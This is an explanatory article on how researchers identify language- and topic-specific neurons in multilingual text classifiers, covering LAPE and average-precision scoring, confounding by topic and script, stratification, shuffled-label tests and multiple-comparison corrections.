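# Language-specific and topic-specific units in multilingual text classifiers: telling a feature from a data artefact

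## What a specialised unit is and three ways it can mislead

A multilingual text classifier is a neural network that takes a text in any of several languages and assigns it one of a fixed set of classes, such as an emotion, a news subject, or spam or not spam. To choose a class, the network computes long lists of numbers, and researchers often examine these one at a time to learn how it works. They may find, for example, that a single neuron takes high values on Arabic texts and stays close to zero on Dutch ones. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) counted 111 Arabic-only neurons in an emotion classifier.

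Calling such a neuron "the Arabic neuron" could be misleading, because the observation comes from one set of texts, and the Arabic texts in that set differ from the Dutch ones in more than language. They use a different alphabet, and they may come from news sites while the Dutch ones come from shop reviews. Whether the name is accurate depends on which of these differences activates the neuron, on what the classifier learned from its own training texts, and on how many neurons someone searched before finding this one.

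### Inside a multilingual classifier

People often build such a classifier from a pretrained encoder, a network that already turns text into useful vectors. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced XLM-R, a widely used encoder trained on web text in 100 languages.

The encoder first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. XLM-R has a single vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens for all its languages, so an Arabic word and a Dutch word mostly become different tokens, while a number or a brand name in Latin letters can become the same token in both. Each token then becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. The smaller version of XLM-R has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. Within a layer, attention moves information between token positions and a feed-forward block (MLP) transforms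 each position separately. Each of them adds its output to what is already there. Leaving out normalisation steps,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ holds the activations after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms.

Pretraining needs no class labels. Conneau and colleagues hid some of the tokens and trained the network to predict them. Because the amount of text varies greatly between languages, they drew training batches from language $i$ with a probability proportional to $p_i^{0.3}$, where $p_i$ is its share of the data. A language with 100 times as much text as another is then drawn only about four times as often. An earlier model in the same line also received a vector identifying the input language. XLM-R does not, so any unit in it that tracks language must do so from the characters and tokens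 of the text.

To turn the encoder into a classifier, a developer adds a classification layer and trains the network further on labelled texts, a step known as fine-tuning. The classification layer takes only one vector as input: the activation after the last layer at a marker that stands in front of every text. By then attention has had twelve chances to move information to that position, and the vector, $v$, serves as a summary of the whole text. In the simplest design the score of class $c$ is

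$$s_c = w_c \cdot v + b_c,$$

and the class with the highest score wins. Later on, somebody who wants to study the finished classifier runs a further collection of texts through it and records the activations. These analysis texts need not resemble the training texts at all, which will matter below.

A *unit* is any internal element whose activation researchers can measure. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use the term for both neurons and sparse-autoencoder features in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*.

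A neuron is a single coordinate of a layer's activation vector. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2022) uses the word in roughly this sense for a dimension of any component's output, so the output of one layer in BERT, an older encoder of similar size, has 768 neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is stricter and requires a "privileged basis", meaning that something in the architecture gives the network an incentive to line up meaningful properties with coordinates. An MLP block provides some incentive because a nonlinear function inside it acts on each coordinate separately. The running sum between layers has no such operation. One could rotate its axes, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same network with entirely different "neurons". The summary vector also lacks a privileged basis,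 so there is rather little reason to expect a single coordinate of it to mean anything on its own.

A sparse-autoencoder feature is a direction in activation space instead of a coordinate. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, researchers find such directions by training a second network on the activations $h$ of the first. It computes a longer vector $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b)$ and rebuilds the original as $\hat h = W_{\text{out}}z$, and in the standard form its training minimises

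$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term encourages an accurate copy, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. With eight features per coordinate, 768 coordinates give 6,144 features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is that feature's direction.

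A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property of the input, such as its language. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about the property or something correlated with it, but the network may not use that information. A probe with enough capacity can also memorise its training examples, so researchers often train it on random labels too and subtract the resulting accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels.

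Ablation addresses use. Researchers fix a unit's activation at zero or at an average value, rerun the text and record the change,

$$\Delta = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{run with the unit fixed}),$$

where $M$ might be the score of the correct class. A large $\Delta$ means that the unit matters for this output. A small one is weaker evidence than it looks, because other units may carry the same information.

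### What else could make a unit look Arabic

At least six explanations could account for a unit that is active on the Arabic half of a collection and inactive on the Dutch half. Telling them apart requires texts that the collection may not contain.

- The unit follows the language itself. It should then stay active on Arabic about any subject, in any spelling.
- It follows the script. Persian and Urdu should set it off too, and Arabic in Latin letters should not.
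- It follows particular tokens or names. A single frequent word would do. Arabic texts without the word leave the unit quiet, and a Dutch text that quotes it may not.
- It follows a topic, say politics, that happens to dominate the Arabic texts.
- It follows a genre or a source: the style of news agencies, the usual length of a post on one website, a standard line at the foot of every page.
- It follows a class. If most of the Arabic texts are angry and few of the Dutch ones are, a unit that tracks anger in every language will look Arabic.

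Script deserves particular suspicion. Verma and colleagues worked with general language models from the Llama and Gemma families, not with classifiers. They picked out language-specific units with Language Activation Probability Entropy (LAPE), a score that is low when a unit is active mostly in few languages. Then they rewrote the same sentences in Latin letters and ran the search again. For Hindi the two searches returned almost completely different units, while shuffling the order of the words changed much less. A set of units that encoded Hindi as a language should have survived the change of alphabet. (A unit can drop below the cut-off of a score without falling silent, so "different units" is not quite the same as "no response".)

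An odder case comes from ParsBERT, an encoder for Persian. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applies the same LAPE score to it and finds large numbers of "Japanese-specific" neurons in almost every layer, although the model was trained only on Persian. It finds few or none for English, French, German and Turkish. The paper attributes this to differences in script and orthography. A response to characters that were very rare in the training data would produce the same score, and it is hard to see what else these neurons could have learned about Japanese.

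Genre can be just as hard to separate from language, since a network may join the two in one unit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists a neuron in a general language model whose description combines Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes with a religious or formal setting. The neuron could respond to Arabic, or to a formal register that appeared only in Arabic in the test texts. The description isn't enough to tell which, so someone would have to test the neuron on informal Arabic and on scripture in other languages.

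### Mistaken reading, learned shortcut, chance pattern

A unit's name can be wrong or misleading for different reasons, and the fix depends on the reason.

In a mistaken reading, the unit responds to something other than the property it is named for, and the two coincided in the texts the researcher examined. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example, a neuron that looked like a detector of questions about song titles in one set of texts but picked out sentences that open with a date in Wikipedia. The network was the same in both trials, so the error came from the choice of texts, and other texts were enough to expose it.

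A learned shortcut is a problem in the classifier itself. Suppose a company trains a classifier to separate complaints from thank-you notes, and nearly all the Arabic messages in its training set happen to be complaints. The network can then lower its training error by giving a unit that responds to Arabic a positive weight in the score for "complaint". It is correct to call this an Arabic unit, because it responds to Arabic even in a carefully balanced set of analysis texts. But the link from Arabic to "complaint" is spurious, and the classifier can mislabel Arabic thank-you notes because of it. A better choice of analysis texts can reveal this link but not remove it, because the network learned it from the training set. Removing it requires changing the training texts or intervening in the network.

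A chance pattern can appear when a search tests many units. The smaller XLM-R has $12 \times 768 = 9{,}216$ layer-output coordinates at the position of the summary vector alone. If none were related to language and each had a 1% chance of passing the test for "Arabic", about 92 would pass. The remedy is to repeat the same search with shuffled language labels, or with random directions in place of neurons, and count the "specialised" units it finds.

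Bolukbasi and colleagues did the second of these with human readers. They showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set had been chosen. Both annotators saw a pattern in the ten sentences with the highest activation for 20 of 25 neurons (80%) and 27 of 33 random directions (82%). They saw one in 4 of 29 sets of sentences drawn at random (14%). The samples are small and the study covers one English encoder, but the similar results for neurons and random directions are a problem for anyone who names neurons by reading their top sentences. Part of their explanation is that similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space, so the far end of almost any direction holds a cluster with a theme. A theme among the top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that a neuron is special, though this does not make the neurons meaningless.

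One unit can have more than one of these faults. In the company's classifier, for example, the Arabic unit is a learned shortcut, and a researcher could also misread it as a detector of angry wording.

### One unit, several meanings

The name "Arabic neuron" can still mislead even when the analysis uses parallel text (the same content in several languages, aligned sentence by sentence), the classes are balanced, and the result holds up against shuffled labels. The neuron may also respond to something other than Arabic.

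Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it is active for several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which two distinct concepts must each produce a large activation, and intervening on those activations must change the behaviour associated with each concept. For example, a neuron could respond to both Arabic and chemical formulas, but a parallel corpus of travel advice would reveal only the response to Arabic. The finding that the neuron is more active on Arabic than on Dutch would be correct, but switching it off might also damage the classification of chemistry texts in Dutch.

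One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not anyone has found a unit for it. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, a network kept the two most important, each on its own axis, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

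Suppose one corner of the pentagon lies on the first axis and stands for "Arabic text". Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$, so when a neighbouring feature such as legal wording is present at full strength, the first coordinate is 0.31 even if the text contains no Arabic. Either of the two far corners gives $\cos 144^\circ \approx -0.81$. A network can tolerate this interference as long as features rarely occur together, and a nonlinear function that cuts off negative values removes part of it. Whichever texts a researcher chooses, the coordinate still represents mostly Arabic and, slightly, the four other features.

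It is uncertain how far this carries over to real encoders, as Elhage and colleagues themselves warn. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Multilingual encoders do seem to be short of capacity. When Conneau and colleagues raised the number of pretraining languages from 7 to 100 at a fixed model size, accuracy on a sentence-inference task fell from 71.8% to 67.7%. This drop is evidence that languages compete for capacity, some of it in the shared vocabulary, but not that their features share directions.

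Sparse autoencoders are partly a response to this problem, and many of their features do respond to a narrower range of things than neurons do. But they are prone to absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" if "short" has its own feature. An "Arabic" feature could skip Arabic legal texts in the same way, and would then look topic-specific because it responds to Arabic on every subject except law. The features also depend on the training run. Barez and colleagues report that after training the same autoencoder twice on the same data, with different random starting values, researchers often find that fewer than half of the features recur.

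## How units are scored, and how an unbalanced corpus distorts the score

To call a unit Arabic-specific, a researcher must first reduce its activations on thousands of texts to a single number. The two main scores are average precision and LAPE. Both come from work on language models that generate text, but they can be used on any network whose activations can be recorded, including classifiers. Neither formula accounts for a text's subject or source.

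### Average precision

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treated every neuron as a crude language detector. They took 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged the output of neuron $m$ over the $T_i$ tokens of text $i$:

$$z_{m,i} = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{m,i,t}.$$

Suppose the target language is French. One ranks all 3,000 texts by $z_{m,i}$ and looks at where the French ones land. For the top $n$ texts, precision $P_n$ is the share that are French, and recall $R_n$ is the share of all French texts that the top $n$ contain. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and the usual estimate is

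$$\mathrm{AP}_m = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n .$$

A neuron that activates more strongly on every French text than on any other text scores 1. A neuron with no relation to French scores about the share of French texts in the collection, here 1/6. A score of 0.8 is therefore far above chance in this collection, but it is about what an unrelated neuron would score if 80% of the texts were French.

Kojima and colleagues kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision for each language and the 1,000 with the lowest, because a neuron whose activation reliably drops on French is as informative as one whose activation rises. Most of these neurons were in the first and last few layers. To test whether they affect the output, the researchers fixed all 2,000 at their median values on texts in the target language and generated text from the models without a prompt. In the smallest model of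 the multilingual XGLM family, the share of texts in the target language rose from 9.3% to 88.3%, averaged over the six languages. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it rose only from 14.5% to 35.7%.

They also report that the sets for any two languages overlap by less than 5%, but every pair still overlaps more than chance would predict. The smallest XGLM model has 221,184 neurons, so two random sets of 2,000 would share only about $2000^2/221{,}184 \approx 18$. The actual overlaps run from 21 (French and Japanese) to 93 (French and Chinese). Oddly, French shares more with Chinese than with Spanish (57).

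### Language Activation Probability Entropy

LAPE measures how often a neuron is active instead of how strongly. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced it for neurons inside the feed-forward blocks. For each language $k$ they took the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation $a$ is above zero, normalised these shares across languages, and computed the entropy:

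$$p_k = P(a > 0 \mid \text{language } k), \qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_l p_l}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k .$$

The result is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language and $\ln K$ if it is equally active in all $K$ languages.

Normalising discards the overall activation level, so a neuron active on 74% of tokens in one language and 26% in another gets the same score as one active on 0.74% and 0.26%. Tang and colleagues therefore also required a neuron to exceed a minimum activation rate in at least one language. They set the minimum at the 95th percentile of all rates, which was 0.515 in their largest model, and took the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE. Because this search takes a fixed percentage of neurons, it will return some from practically any network, whether or not the network has specialised. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language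 Models* (2025), which applies the score to programming languages, warns that the results depend heavily on these thresholds.

"Specific" is used loosely here. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its score is low enough. The same paper also applies LAPE to sparse-autoencoder features. Verma and colleagues use the more cautious term "language-associated". The score also depends on which languages are compared, as Tang and colleagues note. Adding Persian to a collection could reclassify an "Arabic" neuron as shared without any change in the network.

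Tang and colleagues computed LAPE on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, for six or seven languages depending on the model. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, they found about 23,000 language-specific neurons among 2.29 million, mostly near the bottom and top of the network. Each language had roughly 5,000 to 6,000, except English, which had 836. Setting a language's neurons to zero mainly hurt the model's prediction of text in that language, with some damage to related languages. GPT-4's grade for the model's answers to Chinese questions, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.30 to 2.46 with the Chinese neurons off, but only to 4.18 with random neurons off.

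Later work reproduced only part of this result. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to newer models, with 21 languages and a corpus that adds web text to Wikipedia. In Llama 3.1, the language-specific neurons were concentrated in layers 17 to 28, with few in the early layers. The models, languages and corpus had all changed, so it's unclear which made the difference. Languages in non-Latin scripts also had more neurons (1,492 for Tibetan and 781 for Hindi, against about 380 for Swedish), which fits the suspicion that some of these neurons respond to script.

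LAPE uses zero as the threshold between active and inactive. That is sensible for a neuron's value straight after an activation function, but a coordinate of a classifier's summary vector has no natural threshold, so a researcher would have to pick another one or use average precision. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares whole distributions of activations without a threshold.

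The two founding studies differ in how well their texts match across languages. Tang and colleagues used equal amounts of text per language but sampled each language's documents separately, so the French articles may not cover the same subjects as the Vietnamese ones. Kojima and colleagues drew half of their texts from FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in every language, and the rest from PAWS-X, a multilingual set of paraphrases. Differences in subject matter are therefore much less of a concern for the neurons they identified.

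### A sport unit that looks like a language unit

Take a collection with two languages and two topics. Language A has 800 texts about sport and 200 about politics. Language B has 200 about sport and 800 about politics. One unit is active on 90% of the sport texts and 10% of the politics texts, in both languages. (The example counts texts, where LAPE proper counts tokens, to keep the arithmetic short.)

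The unit's activation rate is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$ in A and $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$ in B. These add up to 1, so normalising leaves them as they are, and

$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -0.74\ln 0.74 - 0.26\ln 0.26 \approx 0.573,$$

against a maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Average precision gives the same impression. If the unit is simply on or off, 74% of the texts that activate it are in A, and its average precision as a detector of A is $0.74 \times 0.74 + 0.26 \times 0.5 \approx 0.678$, where chance is 0.5.

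A unit that really follows language, active on 74% of A texts and 26% of B texts whatever their topic, would produce all the same numbers. Neither score can distinguish the two units, and adding more texts in the same proportions would not help. Equal sample sizes don't solve the problem either, since both languages already have 1,000 texts.

A unit could also be active on 90% of the A texts about sport and on 10% of all other texts. Such a unit might respond to the names of football clubs that only A's newspapers write about.

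| Unit | A sport | A politics | B sport | B politics | All A | All B | LAPE | LAPE, topics balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport unit | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 74% | 26% | 0.573 | 0.693 |
| Language-A unit | 74% | 74% | 26% | 26% | 74% | 26% | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| A-sport unit | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 74% | 10% | 0.365 | 0.451 |

The A-sport unit has the lowest entropy of the three, so LAPE ranks it as the most language-specific, although the unit responds to A's politics texts exactly as it does to texts in B.

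### Comparing within topics

The simplest remedy is to compare the languages within each topic, which statisticians call stratification. For the sport unit, the figure is 90% in both languages among sport texts and 10% in both among politics texts, so the difference between languages is zero within each topic.

Among the 1,000 sport texts, 800 are in A, so the sport unit's average precision for A within sport is 0.80. This is exactly the chance level for this subset, even though it is higher than the earlier 0.678.

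To get back to one number per language, one can average over topics $t$ with the same weights $w_t$ in both languages:

$$\tilde p_k = \sum_t w_t\, p_{k,t}.$$

With equal weights, the sport unit has a rate of 0.50 in both languages, so its LAPE is 0.693, the maximum. The language-A unit's LAPE stays at 0.573.

A researcher can do this by discarding texts until all four combinations have 200, which leaves 800 of the 2,000, or by keeping everything and counting each of A's politics texts 2.5 times and each of its sport texts 0.625 times. Unequal weights make an estimate noisier. A common measure of the lost precision is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, the number of equally weighted texts that would give about the same precision. Here, weighting gives 640 per language, compared with 400 after discarding. If only 10 of A's 1,000 texts were about politics, the weighted figure for A would drop to about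 40.

Balancing removes the sport unit from the list, but it doesn't remove the A-sport unit, whose balanced rates are 50% in A and 10% in B. A researcher who stopped there would report a language unit. The gap between A and B is 80 percentage points among sport texts and zero among politics texts, and the average gap of 40 points is true of neither topic. It also depends on the weights: with 80% of the weight on sport it would be 64 points, and with 20% it would be 16. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one property depends on the value of another. One can measure it as

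$$(p_{A,\text{sport}} - p_{B,\text{sport}}) - (p_{A,\text{politics}} - p_{B,\text{politics}}),$$

which is 0.8 for the A-sport unit and 0 for both of the others. It seems sensible, then, to print the rates for every combination before averaging anything.

Stratification works only for properties that somebody has recorded. Within sport, the A and B texts may still differ in script, website and length. Recording more properties helps up to a point, but two languages, five topics, four sources and three length bands already make 120 combinations, and some of them will probably be empty. (Parallel text gets around much of this by holding the content fixed.)

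### Combinations with no texts

Suppose all 1,000 of A's texts are about sport and B is unchanged. The sport unit's raw rates are then 90% in A and 26% in B, and its LAPE falls to 0.532, so the unit looks more specific to A than before.

Reweighting cannot fix this. The weight for A's politics texts would be 0.5/0, which is undefined, and the rate it should multiply, $p_{A,\text{politics}}$, is unknown. That rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the balanced rate for A could be anything from 0.45 to 0.95. The balanced rate for B is 0.50, so we can't tell from these texts which language has the higher balanced rate.

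A statistical model can estimate the missing rate by assuming that the effects of language and topic are additive. For the A-sport unit, that assumption predicts a rate on A's politics texts of $0.9 + 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, but the true rate is 0.1. The prediction is wrong because the assumption excludes any interaction between language and topic, which is what someone would want to detect.

The languages can still be compared within sport. This comparison rules out a language difference for the sport unit there and shows a real one for the A-sport unit, though it can't show whether that difference extends to politics. If A had only sport texts and B only politics texts, even this comparison would be impossible, and a perfect sport unit and a perfect language unit would agree on every text in the collection. The only solution is to find texts of the missing kind. Until then, a study should leave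 the question open. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this in a different setting. When it has fewer than eight independent groups of matched examples for choosing components or for evaluating them, it records the target as "not testable" and gives no p-value.

### Shuffled labels

The standard check against chance patterns is to keep the activations, deal out the language labels at random among the texts, and compute the score again. After $R$ such shuffles, of which $r$ give a score at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is

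$$p = \frac{r+1}{R+1}.$$

A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles cannot give a p-value below about 0.001. The test should shuffle labels between whole texts rather than individual tokens, because tokens from the same text tend to activate a unit together. Treating them as independent underestimates how large a difference can arise by chance.

The sport unit passes this test easily. Its rates in A and B differ by 48 points, while about 95% of the shuffled differences lie within 4.4 points of zero. The unit's association with language A is therefore not due to chance, but the test doesn't show that language causes it. A free shuffle also removes the association between language and topic. The shuffled "A" has about as many politics texts as sport texts, so the unit's rate can be higher in the real A just because A contains more sport.

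Shuffling the labels within each topic fixes this. A then keeps its 800 sport texts and 200 politics texts in every shuffled collection. For the sport unit, the shuffled differences centre on 48 points, so the real value is typical of them. For the language-A unit, the shuffled differences centre on about 17 points, well below the real 48, so that unit still passes. If A had only sport texts and B only politics texts, shuffling within topics would change nothing, so every shuffled score would equal the real one and $p$ would be 1.

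Researchers already use restricted shuffles of this kind for other confounds. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) exchanges category labels only between words of similar length. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the attention heads (parallel parts of an attention step) that matter for two tasks. It shuffles heads only within layers, because important heads may cluster in certain layers and make an unrestricted shuffle too lenient. The overlaps in XGLM call for the same caution because the selected neurons are concentrated in a few layers. Two random sets from those layers would share more than 18 neurons, which may explain some of the excess.

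### Searching through many units

A p-value of 0.001 is weaker evidence when the unit was chosen for scoring best among many, such as the 768 coordinates of the smaller XLM-R's summary vector.

Bonferroni's correction, the crudest, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/768 \approx 0.000065$. A p-value that low requires at least 15,359 shuffles. Holm's version is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/768$, the next with $0.05/767$, and so on until one fails. Both methods limit the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the selected units. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $0.05k/768$, and selects the first $k$ units. With 40 units selected, the limit is 0.0026, and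 1,000 shuffles are enough to produce a p-value below it.

Another way to correct for the number of tests is to compare each feature with the largest difference that arises by chance. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked for features that distinguish a language model's answers to introspective questions from its recipes and repair instructions. They divided the samples at random 200 times, each time recording only the largest difference across tens of thousands of features. A real feature's difference has to exceed these maxima. This method also accounts for the tendency of units in one network to rise and fall together, which makes Bonferroni's correction stricter than necessary.

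Corrections like these change conclusions. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) studied a network for medical tables, not text, and looked for the neuron that responds most exclusively to a single diagnosis code. After a Bonferroni correction over all pairs of neurons and codes, the top neuron was significant in two of four prediction tasks. Ranking first is weak evidence by itself, since some neuron always does. In one of the two tasks without a significant result, the top neuron had a stronger association with its code than any other neuron in the network, yet the corrected test gave $p = 1.00$.

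A shuffle test should also repeat every step of the search on the shuffled labels. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) describes a direction in language models that orders social roles from individuals to large institutions. The evidence for this ordering was strong when the researchers kept the direction fixed and shuffled only the labels. It was weaker when they used the original method to rebuild the direction from each set of shuffled labels.

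Many studies avoid part of this problem by selecting units on one sample and testing them on another. If 768 units have no relation to language and each is active on half of all texts, then with 100 texts per language the best unit will show a difference of about 22 points by luck alone, say 61% in A and 39% in B. On a fresh sample, its expected difference is zero. Testing it on the original sample is called double dipping in neuroscience. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a typical case, in which researchers sort brain cells by their activity before a treatment. The quiet cells then appear to respond with an increase, but cells that were quiet by luck would become more active without any treatment.

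A fresh sample from the same corpus has the same imbalance, so the sport unit would again be active on 74% of A and 26% of B, and the result would appear to replicate. The second sample has to break the link between language and topic. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* partly does this by selecting neurons on Wikipedia text and testing them on both other Wikipedia text and FLORES+, a translation benchmark.

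### Control tasks for probes

Random labels can also show how much a probe has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking part-of-speech probes by giving each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and keeping that tag wherever the word occurred. The network could not have learned these tags in training, so a probe that predicts them correctly must have memorised which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

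On ELMo, an older English encoder, a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags, but the linear one gives far better evidence about the activations.

For the language of a whole text, the simplest counterpart is to train the same probe on shuffled language labels. This guards against memorising but not against confounds. In the example, a probe that reads only the sport unit and answers "A" whenever that unit is active would be right on 74% of the texts, and on about half of them after shuffling. Its selectivity would be a respectable 24 points, even though all of it comes from topic.

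Control tasks have critics even within probing research. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control. The ideal probe for the control therefore just memorises each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, less than 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether random labels guarantee that the activations contain nothing useful for the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which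 takes the probe's effort into account and needs less tuning. Selectivity is still in use, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

Researchers who use a probe to rank neurons often judge the ranking by how well the same probe does with only the top few. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed why this is unreliable. They studied grammatical properties such as gender and tense in nine languages, using pretrained multilingual BERT and XLM-R encoders that had not been trained to classify texts. In almost half of 156 combinations of language, property and layer, the top-ranked neurons beat random ones, and random ones beat the lowest-ranked. In the others, one type of probe did better with random or even the lowest-ranked neurons than the other type did with its own top-ranked neurons.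 High accuracy from a few neurons can therefore come from a strong probe, so a fair test of a ranking also gives the same probe an equal number of random neurons.

The simplest ranking Antverg and Belinkov tried uses no probe. It sorts neurons by how much their average activation differs between groups, such as masculine and feminine words. It usually did worse than the other rankings in the probing tests. But when they shifted the values of its top neurons in multilingual BERT, the predicted word changed only in the intended property more often than when they shifted the neurons picked by the probes. So the neurons that best predict a property in a probe need not be the ones the model relies on.

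## Specialised neurons reported in trained text classifiers

Two recent studies examined individual neurons in trained text classifiers. Singh and colleagues sorted the neurons of a multilingual emotion classifier into "polyglot" and "monolingual" ones. *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data* (Das, Dalal and Hitzler, 2025) matched the neurons of an English-only news classifier to concepts such as software or Iraq. Each study used its own definition of a specialised neuron rather than average precision or LAPE, and the meaning of its counts depends heavily on that definition.

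### An emotion classifier trained on English

The emotion classifier is the smaller XLM-R, fine-tuned on English texts with six labels: neutral, joy, love, anger, fear and sadness. Singh and colleagues tested it on four languages absent from the fine-tuning data. Its macro-F1 was 0.439 on Slovene, 0.433 on Dutch, 0.420 on Japanese and 0.346 on Arabic. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1 for each class, then averages those scores with equal weight.

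These values are modest. The English texts come from EXALT, a collection of tweets that Maladry, Singh and Lefever used for a competition (*Findings of the WASSA 2024 EXALT Shared Task on Explainability*, 2024). The competition's baseline, a similar XLM-R model, scored 0.448 across five European languages. All 14 competing teams beat it, and the best scored 0.630.

For the analysis, Singh and colleagues ran Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovene texts through the classifier and recorded the 768 activations after layer 11, at the marker in front of each text. These neurons can affect the predicted emotion only through layer 12. The researchers then standardised each activation within its language,

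$$z_{i,j} = \frac{a_{i,j} - \mu_{k,j}}{\sigma_{k,j}},$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on text $i$, and $\mu_{k,j}$ and $\sigma_{k,j}$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over all texts in that text's language $k$. Averaging $z$ over the texts with a given label produces one number for each neuron, emotion and language.

They compared these averages between languages with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order. It was 0.94 for Dutch and Slovene, 0.90 for Dutch and Japanese, 0.84 for Arabic and Slovene, and 0.77 for Arabic and Dutch. The researchers attribute the pattern mainly to similarity between languages. That doesn't explain the high correlation between Dutch and Japanese, which they suggest arises because XLM-R was trained on plenty of text in both.

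They also counted a neuron as polyglot for an emotion if its average activation exceeded 0.5 in all four languages, and as monolingual if its activation was high in only one. About 15% of the "emotion-sensitive" neurons were polyglot, about 35% were monolingual, and the rest were only weakly active. Slovene had 13 monolingual neurons, Japanese 98 and Arabic 111. The paper gives no count for Dutch. It is also unclear whether the counts cover one emotion or all six, and whether the percentages refer to all 768 neurons. If the percentages do, about 269 neurons were monolingual, which would leave about 47 for Dutch.

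Singh and colleagues attribute the differences in the counts to how closely each language resembles English. Slovene is closer to English than Arabic and Japanese are, so it can rely on neurons that the languages share, while the other two need more neurons of their own. They suggest, for example, that Arabic expressions of anger often contain intensifiers and idioms that European languages lack. They also found that polyglot neurons were especially common for fear and joy and less common for love, which they connect with psychological evidence that basic emotions vary less between cultures than social ones.

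### What an Arabic-only neuron responds to

Standardising within each language removes any difference between languages in a neuron's average activation. Suppose a neuron averages 5 on Arabic texts and 0 on Dutch ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and its activation on angry texts is 0.1 above each language's average. Its standardised average for anger is about 0.1 in both languages, so it counts as neither polyglot nor monolingual. Yet it separates Arabic from Dutch almost perfectly, and would have an average precision close to 1 as a detector of Arabic.

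Each of the 111 Arabic-only neurons has a higher average for some emotion than for Arabic texts in general, but does not reach the threshold for that emotion in the other three languages. Such a neuron may be no more active on Arabic than on Dutch, so calling it an "Arabic neuron" would be a mistake that the standardisation makes easy to overlook.

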